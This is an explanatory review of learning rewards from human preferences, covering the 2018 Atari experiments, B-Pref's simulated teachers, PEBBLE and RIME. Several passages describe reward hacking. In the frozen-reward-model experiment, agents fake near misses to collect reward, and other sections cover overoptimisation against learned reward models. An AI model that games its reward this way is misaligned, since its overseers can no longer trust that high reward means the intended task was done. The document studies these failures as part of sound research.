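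The agent was value-based, unlike the policy-gradient agents of 2017. It estimated the total discounted reward that would follow each possible action and usually took the action with the highest estimate. The algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), trained these estimates to be consistent with the rewards that followed, and pushed the estimate for the demonstrator's action at least 1 above the estimates for the alternatives. The agent learned from its latest million steps and from the demonstrations, which it never discarded. The program stored these steps without rewards and computed a reward with the current reward model each time it reused one, so the rewards for old experience stayed up to date when the reward model changed.

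Training went as follows:

1. The agent learned to copy the demonstrations.
2. It played the game, and the teacher labelled 500 random pairs of clips from that play.
3. The reward model trained on those labels, and the agent went through the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards.
4. In each of 500 rounds, the agent played 100,000 steps, the teacher labelled some new pairs, and the reward model trained on all the labels so far.

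The reward model had the same network layout as in 2017, but with one network instead of three, because an ensemble had not improved the choice of clips. As in 2017, the researchers blanked out the score and hid the ends of games.

The 2018 experiments used six of the seven games from 2017, leaving out Space Invaders, which had no demonstrations. They added three games in which points are hard to find: Hero (rescuing miners), Montezuma's Revenge (exploring a pyramid for keys and treasure) and Private Eye (catching suspects). The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and three shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Even 6,800 labels cover at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.7%. Most labels came from a simulated teacher, with three runs per setting. Contractors provided the labels for a smaller set of experiments, with one run each. In some runs, the program also made labels by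 pairing early clips with demonstration clips and marking the demonstration as better.

### Results on the nine games

Demonstrations and preferences together did better than imitation alone in seven of the nine games according to the paper's abstract, and in all but Private Eye according to its results section. Preferences without demonstrations produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. On Qbert, 1,133 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Enduro was the one game where demonstrations did not help, because the demonstrator played it badly and copying that play held the agent back.

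The next table gives average scores. The learned-reward agents had the full schedule of simulated labels plus the automatic ones.

| Game | Demonstrator | Agent with learned reward | Same algorithm with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
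| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues described the play on Pong and Enduro as superhuman. Their human benchmark was the game tester, whose best result at Pong was a draw, so for Pong this is a low standard. The agent trained on the learned reward outscored the agent trained on the true reward on Pong and Private Eye, but scored lower on the other seven games. The comparison somewhat favors the true-reward agent, since it receives a reward on every step.

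Human labels did better than simulated ones only on BeamRider. On most games the two were similar, and on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong human labels were clearly worse.

### Plotting the learned reward against the true reward

To inspect a reward model, the researchers froze it and its agent at the end of a successful run and let the agent play. They split the play into segments of 25 steps, the length of a labelled clip, added up the learned and the true reward in each, and plotted one total against the other. They repeated this with segments of 1,000 steps.

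With a perfect reward model, every point would lie on a rising straight line. The model need not reproduce the score itself, because comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward or a constant added at each step. If the learned reward is $\hat r = a\,r + b$ with $a > 0$, the totals over $n$ steps satisfy $\hat R = a R + b n$, which is a line.

With simulated labels, the plots for most games came reasonably close to a line, especially over 1,000 steps. On Qbert, the model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but matched the score well over 1,000. Reward sizes were generally hard to learn because a clip worth 10 points gets the same label against a clip worth 11 as against one worth 100. The network can learn the difference only from other pairs that fall in between.

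Totals over long stretches can hide timing errors. A model that gives its reward half a second too early will have almost the right total over 1,000 steps, but the wrong total for some stretches of 25. The plots also cover only situations that a successful agent reaches, and for simulated labels they come from the best run, so they are weak evidence of how the model would score behaviour that this agent never tried.

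The training loss was a poor guide to how closely the learned reward followed the score in the plots. Even a perfect model has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, on a tie, so the share of ties sets a minimum for the overall loss. On Enduro the loss stayed more than four times its minimum, the worst ratio of the nine games, yet the learned reward followed the score closely. Points in Enduro build up continuously with speed, so the simulated teacher often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because of a single point. The reward model could not reproduce those choices, but it learned to penalise crashes, which matter far more.

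### Four causes of failure

When an agent does badly, Ibarz and colleagues distinguished four possible causes:

| Cause | Can it happen with an error-free simulated teacher? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model does not fit the labels | Yes | Uncommon in these games |
| The agent fails to maximise the learned reward | Yes | Enduro in 2017 |
| Some labels are wrong | No | Montezuma's Revenge |
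| The person's goal differs from the score | No | Pong, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge |

With simulated labels, the plots ruled out a poorly fitted reward model as the cause of low returns in most games, which leaves the agent. A comparison with the 2017 results supports this for Enduro, where the 2017 policy-gradient agent scored about 0 with 5,500 simulated labels, while the value-based agent scored 1,400 with only 3,400 labels and no demonstrations. On BeamRider, the 2017 agent scored 10,000 and the value-based agent at most 4,000. A low return can therefore reflect a mismatch between the game and the learning algorithm.

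Seaquest does not fit neatly under any of the four. The player has to bring a submarine up for air, and the agent never learned to. The researchers had hidden the ends of games to remove hints from the task, but this also altered the task. Running out of air now brought only a small penalty, and the agent could more than make up for it by shooting enemies instead of surfacing.

In the runs trained on human labels, the labellers' goals clearly differed from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller marked down clips where the character died, which the score does not punish, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In games that need exploration, labellers also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be heading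 somewhere. The researchers had hoped this would encourage exploration, but it created what they called "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

The 2018 experiments also had the simulated teacher make random mistakes at various rates, to separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of different goals. The human labellers had mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. Random errors at that rate had little effect in most games. This was expected, because the loss tolerates evenly spread errors and, as in 2017, allows for some random answers.

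Performance suffered badly only in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because most pairs of clips in that game contain no points. If only 20 pairs in 1,000 differ in score and 5% of all labels are wrong, there will be about 50 wrong labels and 20 informative ones. Later researchers tested errors that follow a pattern, which are more harmful than random ones.

### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

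The best-known experiment in the paper takes up half a page. For each game, the researchers did the following:

1. They took the finished reward model from the most successful run with the full label schedule.
2. They froze it, so that no new label could change it.
3. They trained a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps, with the frozen model supplying the reward.
4. They recorded both the return that the frozen model predicted and the actual game score.

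The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agent that had trained alongside the reward model, even though the new agent had a good reward model from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted return rose throughout training, but the score climbed and then collapsed as the agent found behaviour that the model overrated. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns more reward than its designers intended by exploiting an error in how the reward is computed.

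*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes what the agents did. In Hero, the agent fired shots that narrowly missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent moved as if to grab a key but didn't. In Private Eye, the agent imitated catching a suspect without catching one.

All three are near misses, as one would expect if the reward model gives some of the credit for a success to the moments just before it. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for closing in on a suspect and 0.5 for the arrest. An agent that closes in once and makes the arrest earns 1, while an agent that closes in ten times without arresting anyone earns 5. The labelled clips may never have exposed the error, because the original agent usually succeeded once it got close.

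### How far continued labelling helps

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when labelling had stopped. While the agent and the reward model trained together, the score sometimes dropped as predicted reward rose, mostly when the labels contained errors, but the score then recovered. Once the near misses became common in the agent's play, they appeared in the clips, and the teacher marked them as no better than doing nothing. The reward model then stopped rewarding them. The researchers concluded that continued feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games.

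That is a fair reading of their results, but the correction would be harder for a person than for the simulated teacher, which uses the game's score and so can't mistake a near miss for a hit. Someone watching a 1.7-second clip might well think a shot that barely misses a spider has hit it, just as the 2017 labellers were fooled by a robot hand that only seemed to hold an object.

The correction also takes time. If the labelling rate falls as the paper's formula describes, the teacher labels about 50 pairs per round at the start and about 5 at the end. Those 5 pairs contain 10 clips out of 100,000 steps of play, so a trick that takes up 1% of the agent's time would appear in a labelled clip about once every million steps. The human labellers worked through new clips only about every six hours, and the agent played another 1.2 million steps in between.

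*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that shares two authors with the Atari paper, also recommended feedback during training. It expressed less confidence about the general problem, saying that the approach's greatest weakness may be the uncertainty over whether better reward models can overcome such exploitation in practice.

Continued labelling may also protect one agent without producing a reward model that works for another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the frozen-model test on HalfCheetah with simulated labels. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each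 frozen model.

Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. In the long runs, almost all the labelled clips showed fast running, so they gave the reward model little evidence about how an untrained agent should improve. An agent's return is therefore a misleading measure of its reward model for anyone who plans to reuse that model. McKinney and colleagues argued that a method which needs its original agent to behave well is really learning a policy, using the reward model as an aid to training.

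Some evidence also comes from language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of labelling, reward-model training and policy training four times on a small language model, using a much larger reward model as the simulated teacher. Exploitation shrank from round to round, and reusing all the earlier labels helped a great deal. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth whatever the settings.

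### Stronger optimisation on the same kind of reward model

The Atari experiment used only one learning algorithm. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, pointed out that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses, so a reward model that works with one agent may fail with a stronger one. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this effect on HalfCheetah, Hopper and simulated robot-arm tasks by varying how hard they optimised against a fixed reward model.

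They used a policy copied from recorded behaviour and trained no agent on the learned reward. At each step, they generated 256 random variations of the policy's next 20 actions. A planner ran each variation in the simulator, scored it with the reward model, and carried out the first action of a weighted average of the variations. In gentle search the weights are nearly even, while in hard search almost all the weight goes to the top-scoring variation. The planner used the real simulator, so it couldn't mispredict the physics. The table gives true returns.

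| Task and labels | Copied policy alone | Gentle search, learned reward | Hard search, learned reward | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
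| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With the learned reward, hard search did worse than gentle search and worse than no search in every row. Hopper is a partial exception to the argument, since hard search hurt there even with the true reward, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and the robot often fell later. Search against the learned reward helped on another arm task, opening a window.

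A bound that Bakshi and Bose proved shows why the strength of the search matters. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best $k$ of $N$ candidate plans, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{predicted gain} - \sigma_e\sqrt{N/k - 1}$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the candidates, and each gain is relative to the candidates' average. Averaging the better half of 256 plans multiplies the error by 1. Picking the single best multiplies it by about 16. This is a worst case, but a planner that picks the highest score is also picking out the plans that the model overrates.

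Accuracy on held-out comparisons ranged from 75% to 97% and did not reveal the failures. The model with the highest accuracy, trained on 300 human labels, was the one whose robot never opened the drawer in 20 attempts at hard search. The labeller could not choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers used true return to label all 300 pairs, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs, so the missing information about close pairs seems to have mattered. Another drawer model predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the plans the planner was choosing between.

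Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most, which extends the 2018 result to a different kind of optimiser. When half of the 500 simulated drawer labels covered episodes the planner had produced, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834, though the drawer still stayed shut in 2 of 10 runs. The human labels came from the study's two authors, and most settings had only ten runs, but the drop in return on the drawer and plate tasks is too large to be due to chance.

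A rising score is not a complete safeguard either. According to *CriticHack* (2026), a robot policy tuned on a reward model that scores camera images became 10.2 percentage points better at opening a drawer, but also learned to act on the wrong object. The reward model correctly ranked successes above failures, but it scored wrong-object attempts above other failures, so training made both successes and wrong-object attempts more common.

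## B-Pref: simulated teachers that make human-like mistakes

Most experiments before 2021 used a simulated teacher that never made a mistake. Ibarz and colleagues had added random errors on Atari, but researchers had no common way to test an algorithm against imperfect labels. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for this, with four tasks, a scoring rule and six simulated teachers, five of which depart from perfect answers in ways that people might.

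Real people would make a better test, but they cost too much. B-Pref's largest budget for a robot-arm task is 20,000 comparisons, which would take one person 17 to 28 hours at the speed of the 2017 contractors. Ten runs of one algorithm on that task would take about 170 to 280 hours. Labels from one run are of limited use in the next, because each agent produces its own clips as it learns. An experimenter also can't look up a person's reward function, so they would have no exact standard for grading the agent.

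A perfect simulated teacher removes these costs, but it is unrealistic because it always picks the clip with the higher total reward, even if the difference is a thousandth of a point. People sometimes press the wrong key, forget how a clip began, or decline to choose.

### How the simulated teacher answers

The teacher receives two segments of equal length and adds up the true reward in each. It then follows four steps:

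1. If both totals are below a threshold, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it gives no label. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth choosing in either clip.
2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, using the probability below.
4. It reverses that choice with probability $\epsilon$, which imitates a slip of the finger.

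The probability in step 3 is the Bradley-Terry rule with two extra parameters:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\sum_{i \in \{0,1\}} \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right)}$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps in a segment. The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the higher total. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta \to \infty$ it always picks the higher total. The discount $\gamma$ sets how much weight earlier steps get. With $\gamma = 1$ every step counts equally, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ each step counts for 10% less than the one after it.

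Each teacher except the Oracle changes one setting:

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Often picks the wrong segment when totals are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | Gives no label when both segments are poor |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | Calls close pairs a tie |
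| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |

The paper's appendix lists the Mistake teacher's error rate as 0, which must be a misprint, since a rate of 0 would make it identical to the Oracle.

The Skip and Equal thresholds are each one tenth of what the current agent earns in an average clip, so they change with the agent's ability. On Walker, where an episode has 1,000 steps and a clip has 50, an agent with an average return of 500 earns 25 per clip, so the threshold is 2.5. When the agent's return reaches 900, the threshold rises to 4.5, and the Equal teacher declares ties between clips that it would earlier have ranked.

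Suppose one segment's total is 1 point higher than the other's. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher follows the plain Bradley-Terry rule and picks the better segment 73.1% of the time. If it then reverses 10% of its answers, it picks the better segment 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 26.9% = 68.5% of the time. B-Pref's own teachers never combine these two errors, but the code allows it. The next table shows the results for other gaps.

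| Gap in total reward | Stoc picks the better segment | Mistake picks the better segment | Both errors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 90% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 90% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90% | 86.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90% | 89.5% |

The Stoc teacher makes its errors on close pairs, where each one does little harm. The Mistake teacher is as likely to mislabel an obvious pair as a close one, and wrong labels on obvious pairs affect the reward model most.

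The Myopic teacher makes systematic errors because it gives later steps more weight. In a 50-step clip, the last 10 steps carry about 65% of the weight. If a robot earns 1 point per step in only the first 40 steps of one clip, and in only the last 10 steps of another, the true totals are 40 and 10. The discounted totals are 3.4 and 6.5, so the Myopic teacher prefers the second clip every time.

One weakness of the Stoc teacher as a standard test is that the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. If a task's rewards were ten times as large, a gap of 1 would become 10, and the same teacher would be right 99.995% of the time. Lee and colleagues made the Skip and Equal thresholds adaptive for this reason, but they kept $\beta$ at 1 on every task.

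### The score

B-Pref grades an algorithm by its normalised return:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the agent trained on preferences}}{\text{average return of the agent trained on the true reward}}$$

Both agents use the same kind of learning algorithm, and B-Pref computes both returns from the true reward. If the preference-trained agent earns 700 and the agent trained on the true reward earns 950, the score is 700/950, or about 0.74. On robot-arm tasks, B-Pref uses the success rate instead of the return. It repeats the test with different numbers of comparisons to measure how efficiently an algorithm uses feedback.

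The ratio separates how much performance is lost by learning from comparisons from how hard the task is, but any fault in the true reward also affects it. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that a Walker agent trained on the suite's own reward could earn the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 comparisons from a human trainer, the agent learned to use both legs. An agent can therefore reach a normalised return of 1 on Walker with an unwanted gait.

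Each B-Pref score is the interquartile mean of ten runs, the average of the middle half of the results. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended this measure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* after running five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drawing small samples of runs, like those in an ordinary study. Median scores varied so much between the small samples that the published ranking of two algorithms was probably the wrong way round. They estimated that a reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs, more than most projects can run. The interquartile mean varied much less, and it resists the outliers that can dominate an ordinary mean.

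The interquartile mean can hide failures. If six of eight runs score 0.9 and two score 0, the interquartile mean is 0.9, but the ordinary mean is 0.675. Someone who plans to train one agent and rely on it would want to know that a quarter of the runs failed. Lee and colleagues also reported ordinary means, medians and 95% confidence intervals, which helps.

### PrefPPO and PEBBLE

The benchmark compares two algorithms. The first, PrefPPO, is the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns from the agent's latest experience and then discards it. The agent therefore never trains on out-of-date rewards as the reward model changes, but it needs a lot of experience.

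PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores experience and learns from it many times. The stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recomputes all of them after each update. The 2018 Atari agent handled old experience in much the same way.

PEBBLE also begins with a period of exploration without any labels. An untrained robot mostly twitches on the floor, and comparing two clips of twitching teaches a reward model very little. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent instead receives an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

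$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest to $s_t$ among the observations in storage. The reward is high when the agent's position and movement are unlike anything it has done before. By the time the teacher sees any clips, they show a wider range of behaviour.

On three locomotion tasks in the PEBBLE experiments, an agent with 1,400 simulated labels matched SAC trained on the true reward, while PrefPPO could not match PPO. Removing components on a four-legged walking task showed that relabelling old experience helped a great deal and exploration helped further. The researchers also taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons they labelled themselves, versus 900 in 2017.

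Three of B-Pref's four researchers had created PEBBLE, so the benchmark was partly a test of their own method. To make the test fairer, the team gave PrefPPO the same exploratory start and the same way of choosing comparisons as PEBBLE, and tuned each algorithm separately for every task.

Two of the tasks, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, come from the DeepMind Control Suite. The other two, Button Press and Sweep Into, come from Meta-world, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The arm pushes a button in the first and sweeps an object into a hole in the second.

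### What the benchmark found

PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO in most settings, with the largest gains on the robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose labels are never wrong, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers.

That result contrasts with the 2018 Atari experiments, where random errors at a similar rate did little harm in most games. One relevant difference is that the Atari reward models allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, whereas B-Pref's used the plain Bradley-Terry rule. Lee and colleagues tested label smoothing as a remedy, replacing a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05, and found only marginal gains. They presented this as the approach of the earlier papers, but the two are not equivalent. Unlike smoothing, the correction by Christiano and colleagues caps the loss from any one label. When the predicted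 totals differ by 5, the loss from a flipped label is 4.8 with smoothing and 2.9 with the correction. The smoothing test also covered only Walker, with 500 comparisons and five runs, so it is weak evidence against the older correction.

On Quadruped, the Skip and Equal teachers led to better agents than the Oracle. For Equal, a likely reason is that the Oracle picks a winner even when the two segments' total rewards are almost the same, and the loss treats that label like any other. A tie label trains the reward model to predict similar totals, which is more accurate.

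The researchers then used the benchmark to test how the program should choose which pairs to show. With PEBBLE on Quadruped, they compared random choice with these alternatives:

- Disagreement picks pairs on which the ensemble's predictions differ most, as in 2017.
- Entropy picks pairs for which a single prediction is closest to 50%.
- Coverage picks pairs that are as unlike one another as possible.
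- Two hybrids first narrow the candidates by disagreement or entropy, then apply coverage.

Choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy worked best. Choosing them for coverage was no better than random choice and slowed the program down. Disagreement and entropy also led to more ties from the Equal teacher, because the pairs that the model is uncertain about are often nearly equal. Agents trained with these two methods still earned higher returns, so a tie on an uncertain pair seems to be more useful than a clear preference on a pair that the model could already predict.

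This is consistent with the 2017 finding that choosing by disagreement gave no clear benefit. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues saw the advantage on Quadruped but not on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. The value of choosing comparisons carefully appears to depend on the task, and a benchmark with four tasks gives little evidence about which tasks benefit.

The timing of the comparisons mattered less. With the total fixed, B-Pref tested a constant number of comparisons per session, a schedule that started with twice as many and decreased, and one that started with half as many and increased. Neither changing schedule gave a large gain on most tasks. The test used only the Oracle teacher, so it doesn't show whether early labels matter more when some are wrong.

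### What the benchmark leaves out

Lee and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent reads its own joint positions and speeds and receives a reward at nearly every step. They left out camera images and sparse rewards, which arrive only on success, because both add difficulties of their own. They also did not test whether a learned reward still works when the physics or starting positions change. The 2018 frozen-model experiments suggest that reusing a learned reward can fail even without such a change.

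Each imperfect teacher has one kind of fault, which makes the cause of a bad result easy to identify, but a real person can be forgetful, careless and indecisive in the same session. Apart from the Myopic teacher, none of them consistently misjudges a particular kind of behaviour, whereas a person might regularly mistake a lunge for a step. Later researchers built teachers whose errors depend on features of the clip.

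Metcalf and colleagues' comparison with crowd labels suggests what the random teachers miss. Keeping only the pairs on which the 50 labellers largely agreed did not meaningfully improve the agents, though it should have if careless mistakes were the main problem with human labels. The human labels also fell short mainly late in training, whereas the Mistake teacher reverses one answer in ten throughout.

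Even the 10% error rate may be low. *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, a 2025 paper on methods that tolerate wrong labels, puts realistic disagreement between human labellers at about 25%. If two people err independently at a rate of $\epsilon$ on questions with a right answer, they disagree in $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ of cases, so 25% disagreement implies an error rate of about 15% each.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

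Researchers still use B-Pref's teachers, often in modified form. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) tested the Stoc and Mistake teachers on Button Press. Their method starts from a rough reward written in advance and uses comparisons to correct it. The table shows how often the robot arm succeeded.

| Training | Stoc | Mistake, 10% | Mistake, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
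| True reward | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Comparisons alone | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Comparisons plus a hand-written starting reward | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |

The success rates for comparisons alone come from PEBBLE in the Stoc column and from a later method, Meta-Reward-Net, in the other two, so the drop from 71.8% to 16.0% may partly reflect the change of method. With the method unchanged, five more wrong labels in every hundred then cut the success rate from 16.0% to 2.3%.

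In a separate test with five volunteers, Cao and colleagues displayed each clip's total reward above the animation as a "soft reference". The volunteers could therefore see much of the information a simulated teacher would have used, so the test is a weak check of how well the method handles human judgement.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, went further towards mixing the errors. They simulated 30 users with different tastes on HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Each user marked single clips as good or bad, and for every label the program picked one of B-Pref's five error types at random. This altered 16% of the labels in the milder setting and 28% in the harsher one. Their method, which groups users with similar tastes and learns one reward model per group, largely kept its lead over the alternatives in both settings.

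Their adaptation also shows how much the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores. A clip's score runs from 0 to 1, and the user calls it good if the score is above 0.5, so no clip can be more than 0.5 from that threshold. With $\beta = 1$, the noisy rule therefore gives the right answer at most 62% of the time, even for the best or worst clip. In B-Pref, the rule with the same $\beta$ is nearly always right when the gap is 5.

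Other recent work keeps the algorithms but changes or drops the imperfect teachers. The teacher in *CLARIFY* (2025) skips pairs under a different rule from B-Pref's. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *SENIOR* (2025) both still include PEBBLE among their methods. *SENIOR* uses a perfect simulated teacher on six Meta-world tasks because this makes evaluation quick.

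## When label errors follow a pattern: a 2026 test of noise-resistant methods

B-Pref's Mistake teacher reverses one answer in ten, regardless of what the two clips show. Such errors are fairly easy to spot because most labels on similar pairs contradict them. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, built a filter that uses these contradictions, and it made PEBBLE much more reliable. Li, Kethireddy and Das, in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the filter on errors that cluster on particular kinds of clips and found that it often did worse than no filter.

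### How RIME picks out suspect labels

RIME uses PEBBLE's learning algorithm but screens the labels each time the reward model trains. It compares every stored label with the model's current prediction, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a label with a clear winner, this is the same as the cross-entropy loss, so a label scores higher the less probable the model finds it. The program then handles each label in one of three ways:

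- If the score is below a lower threshold, the reward model trains on the label as usual.
- If the score is above 6.9, which means that the model gave the label a probability below 1 in 1,000, the program reverses the label and trains on the reversed version.
- If the score is in between, the program leaves the label out of this update but keeps it in storage, so it may return later.

The lower threshold comes from a short proof. Suppose that no correct label has a loss above $\rho$. The model then gives every right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, and every wrong answer at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

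$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, every wrong label has a loss of at least 1.35, so any threshold between 0.3 and 1.35 perfectly separates wrong labels from correct ones. The guarantee fails once $\rho$ exceeds 0.69, the loss at a predicted probability of 50%, because correct and wrong labels can then have the same loss. This happens easily when two clips are nearly equal and the prediction is near 50%.

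In practice, $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels that the program accepted at the previous update, and the threshold has an extra allowance:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + 0.5\,\rho + \beta_t\, s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter starts out lenient. The threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, which correspond to predicted probabilities of 38% and 49%. Late in training on Button Press, the reward model was therefore learning almost entirely from labels that matched its existing predictions.

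Such a filter needs a sensible reward model from the start, or it will throw out good labels. RIME therefore trains the reward model during PEBBLE's exploration phase, before any labels arrive, to predict the artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. This "warm start" also lets the agent keep the value estimates it learned while exploring, whereas PEBBLE resets them.

### What RIME achieved against random errors

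Cheng and colleagues tested five error rates of up to 30%, with ten runs per setting. They used twice as many labels when the rate was 20% or higher. The table averages results over the five rates and gives returns for the first three tasks and success rates for the robot-arm tasks.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50% | 86% |
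| Sweep Into | 19% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 42% |

On Walker with 30% of labels wrong, RIME scored 741 and PEBBLE 431. RIME's score fell to 457 without the warm start and 492 without the lower threshold, but only to 693 without the label reversals. A cruder filter, which drops a fixed share of labels, starting with those with the highest losses, scored 572 on Walker and nearly matched RIME on Quadruped (295 against 301). Label smoothing scored 425 on Walker, no better than PEBBLE alone.

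RIME performed poorly at higher error rates. With 1,000 labels, its Walker return was 498 at 40% errors and 164 at 45%. With 10,000 labels, the return at 40% errors rose only to 555. If errors are random and affect fewer than half the labels, adding labels should eventually overcome them, so something other than a shortage of labels was limiting RIME.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach Hopper a backflip, with 100 labels each. Almost 40% of their answers contradicted the simulated teacher, yet the robot learned to do several flips in a row. The simulated teacher used the handwritten backflip formula from 2017, which the OpenAI researchers had found produced less elegant flips than learning from comparisons did. The students may therefore have contradicted it in some cases because they had a different idea of a good backflip.

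### Errors that depend on the clips

RIME's original tests included one teacher with a consistent bias, B-Pref's Myopic teacher, which judges a clip mostly by its end. RIME handled it well, with a return of 952 on Walker against PEBBLE's 763. Li and colleagues went much further. They fixed the share of wrong labels and varied which pairs received them:

| Error type | Pairs that tend to get the wrong label |
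|---|---|
| Random | Any pair, with equal probability |
| Distance | Clips with nearly the same observations and actions |
| Encoded distance | Clips that a neural network compresses into similar summaries |
| Torque | Clips that differ a lot in average torque |
| Margin | Clips whose total rewards are nearly equal according to the current reward model |
| Mixtures | Pairs with a high weighted score for margin and one of the other three types |

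The first two patterns imitate a person who can't tell similar clips apart. The torque errors imitate someone who finds jerky movement hard to judge. Under the formula for torque errors, the chance of an error is above one half if the first clip has more torque and below one half if the second does. Swapping the clips therefore changes the chance of an error, although the study's own definitions assume that order doesn't matter.

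An eighth pattern was a deliberate worst case that placed errors where RIME's filter would be least likely to detect them. Creating it requires knowing the true reward, so it does not represent ordinary careless labeling.

Li and colleagues trained RIME on Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped from the DeepMind Control Suite, at error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs per setting. Walker and HalfCheetah had 1,000 labels, and Quadruped had 4,000. The table gives the average final returns at the lowest and highest rates and leaves out the worst case.

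| Error type | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 | 575 | 102 |
| Distance | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 | 443 | 89 |
| Encoded distance | 884 | 94 | 601 | 212 | 402 | 130 |
| Torque | 905 | 271 | 642 | 114 | 568 | 107 |
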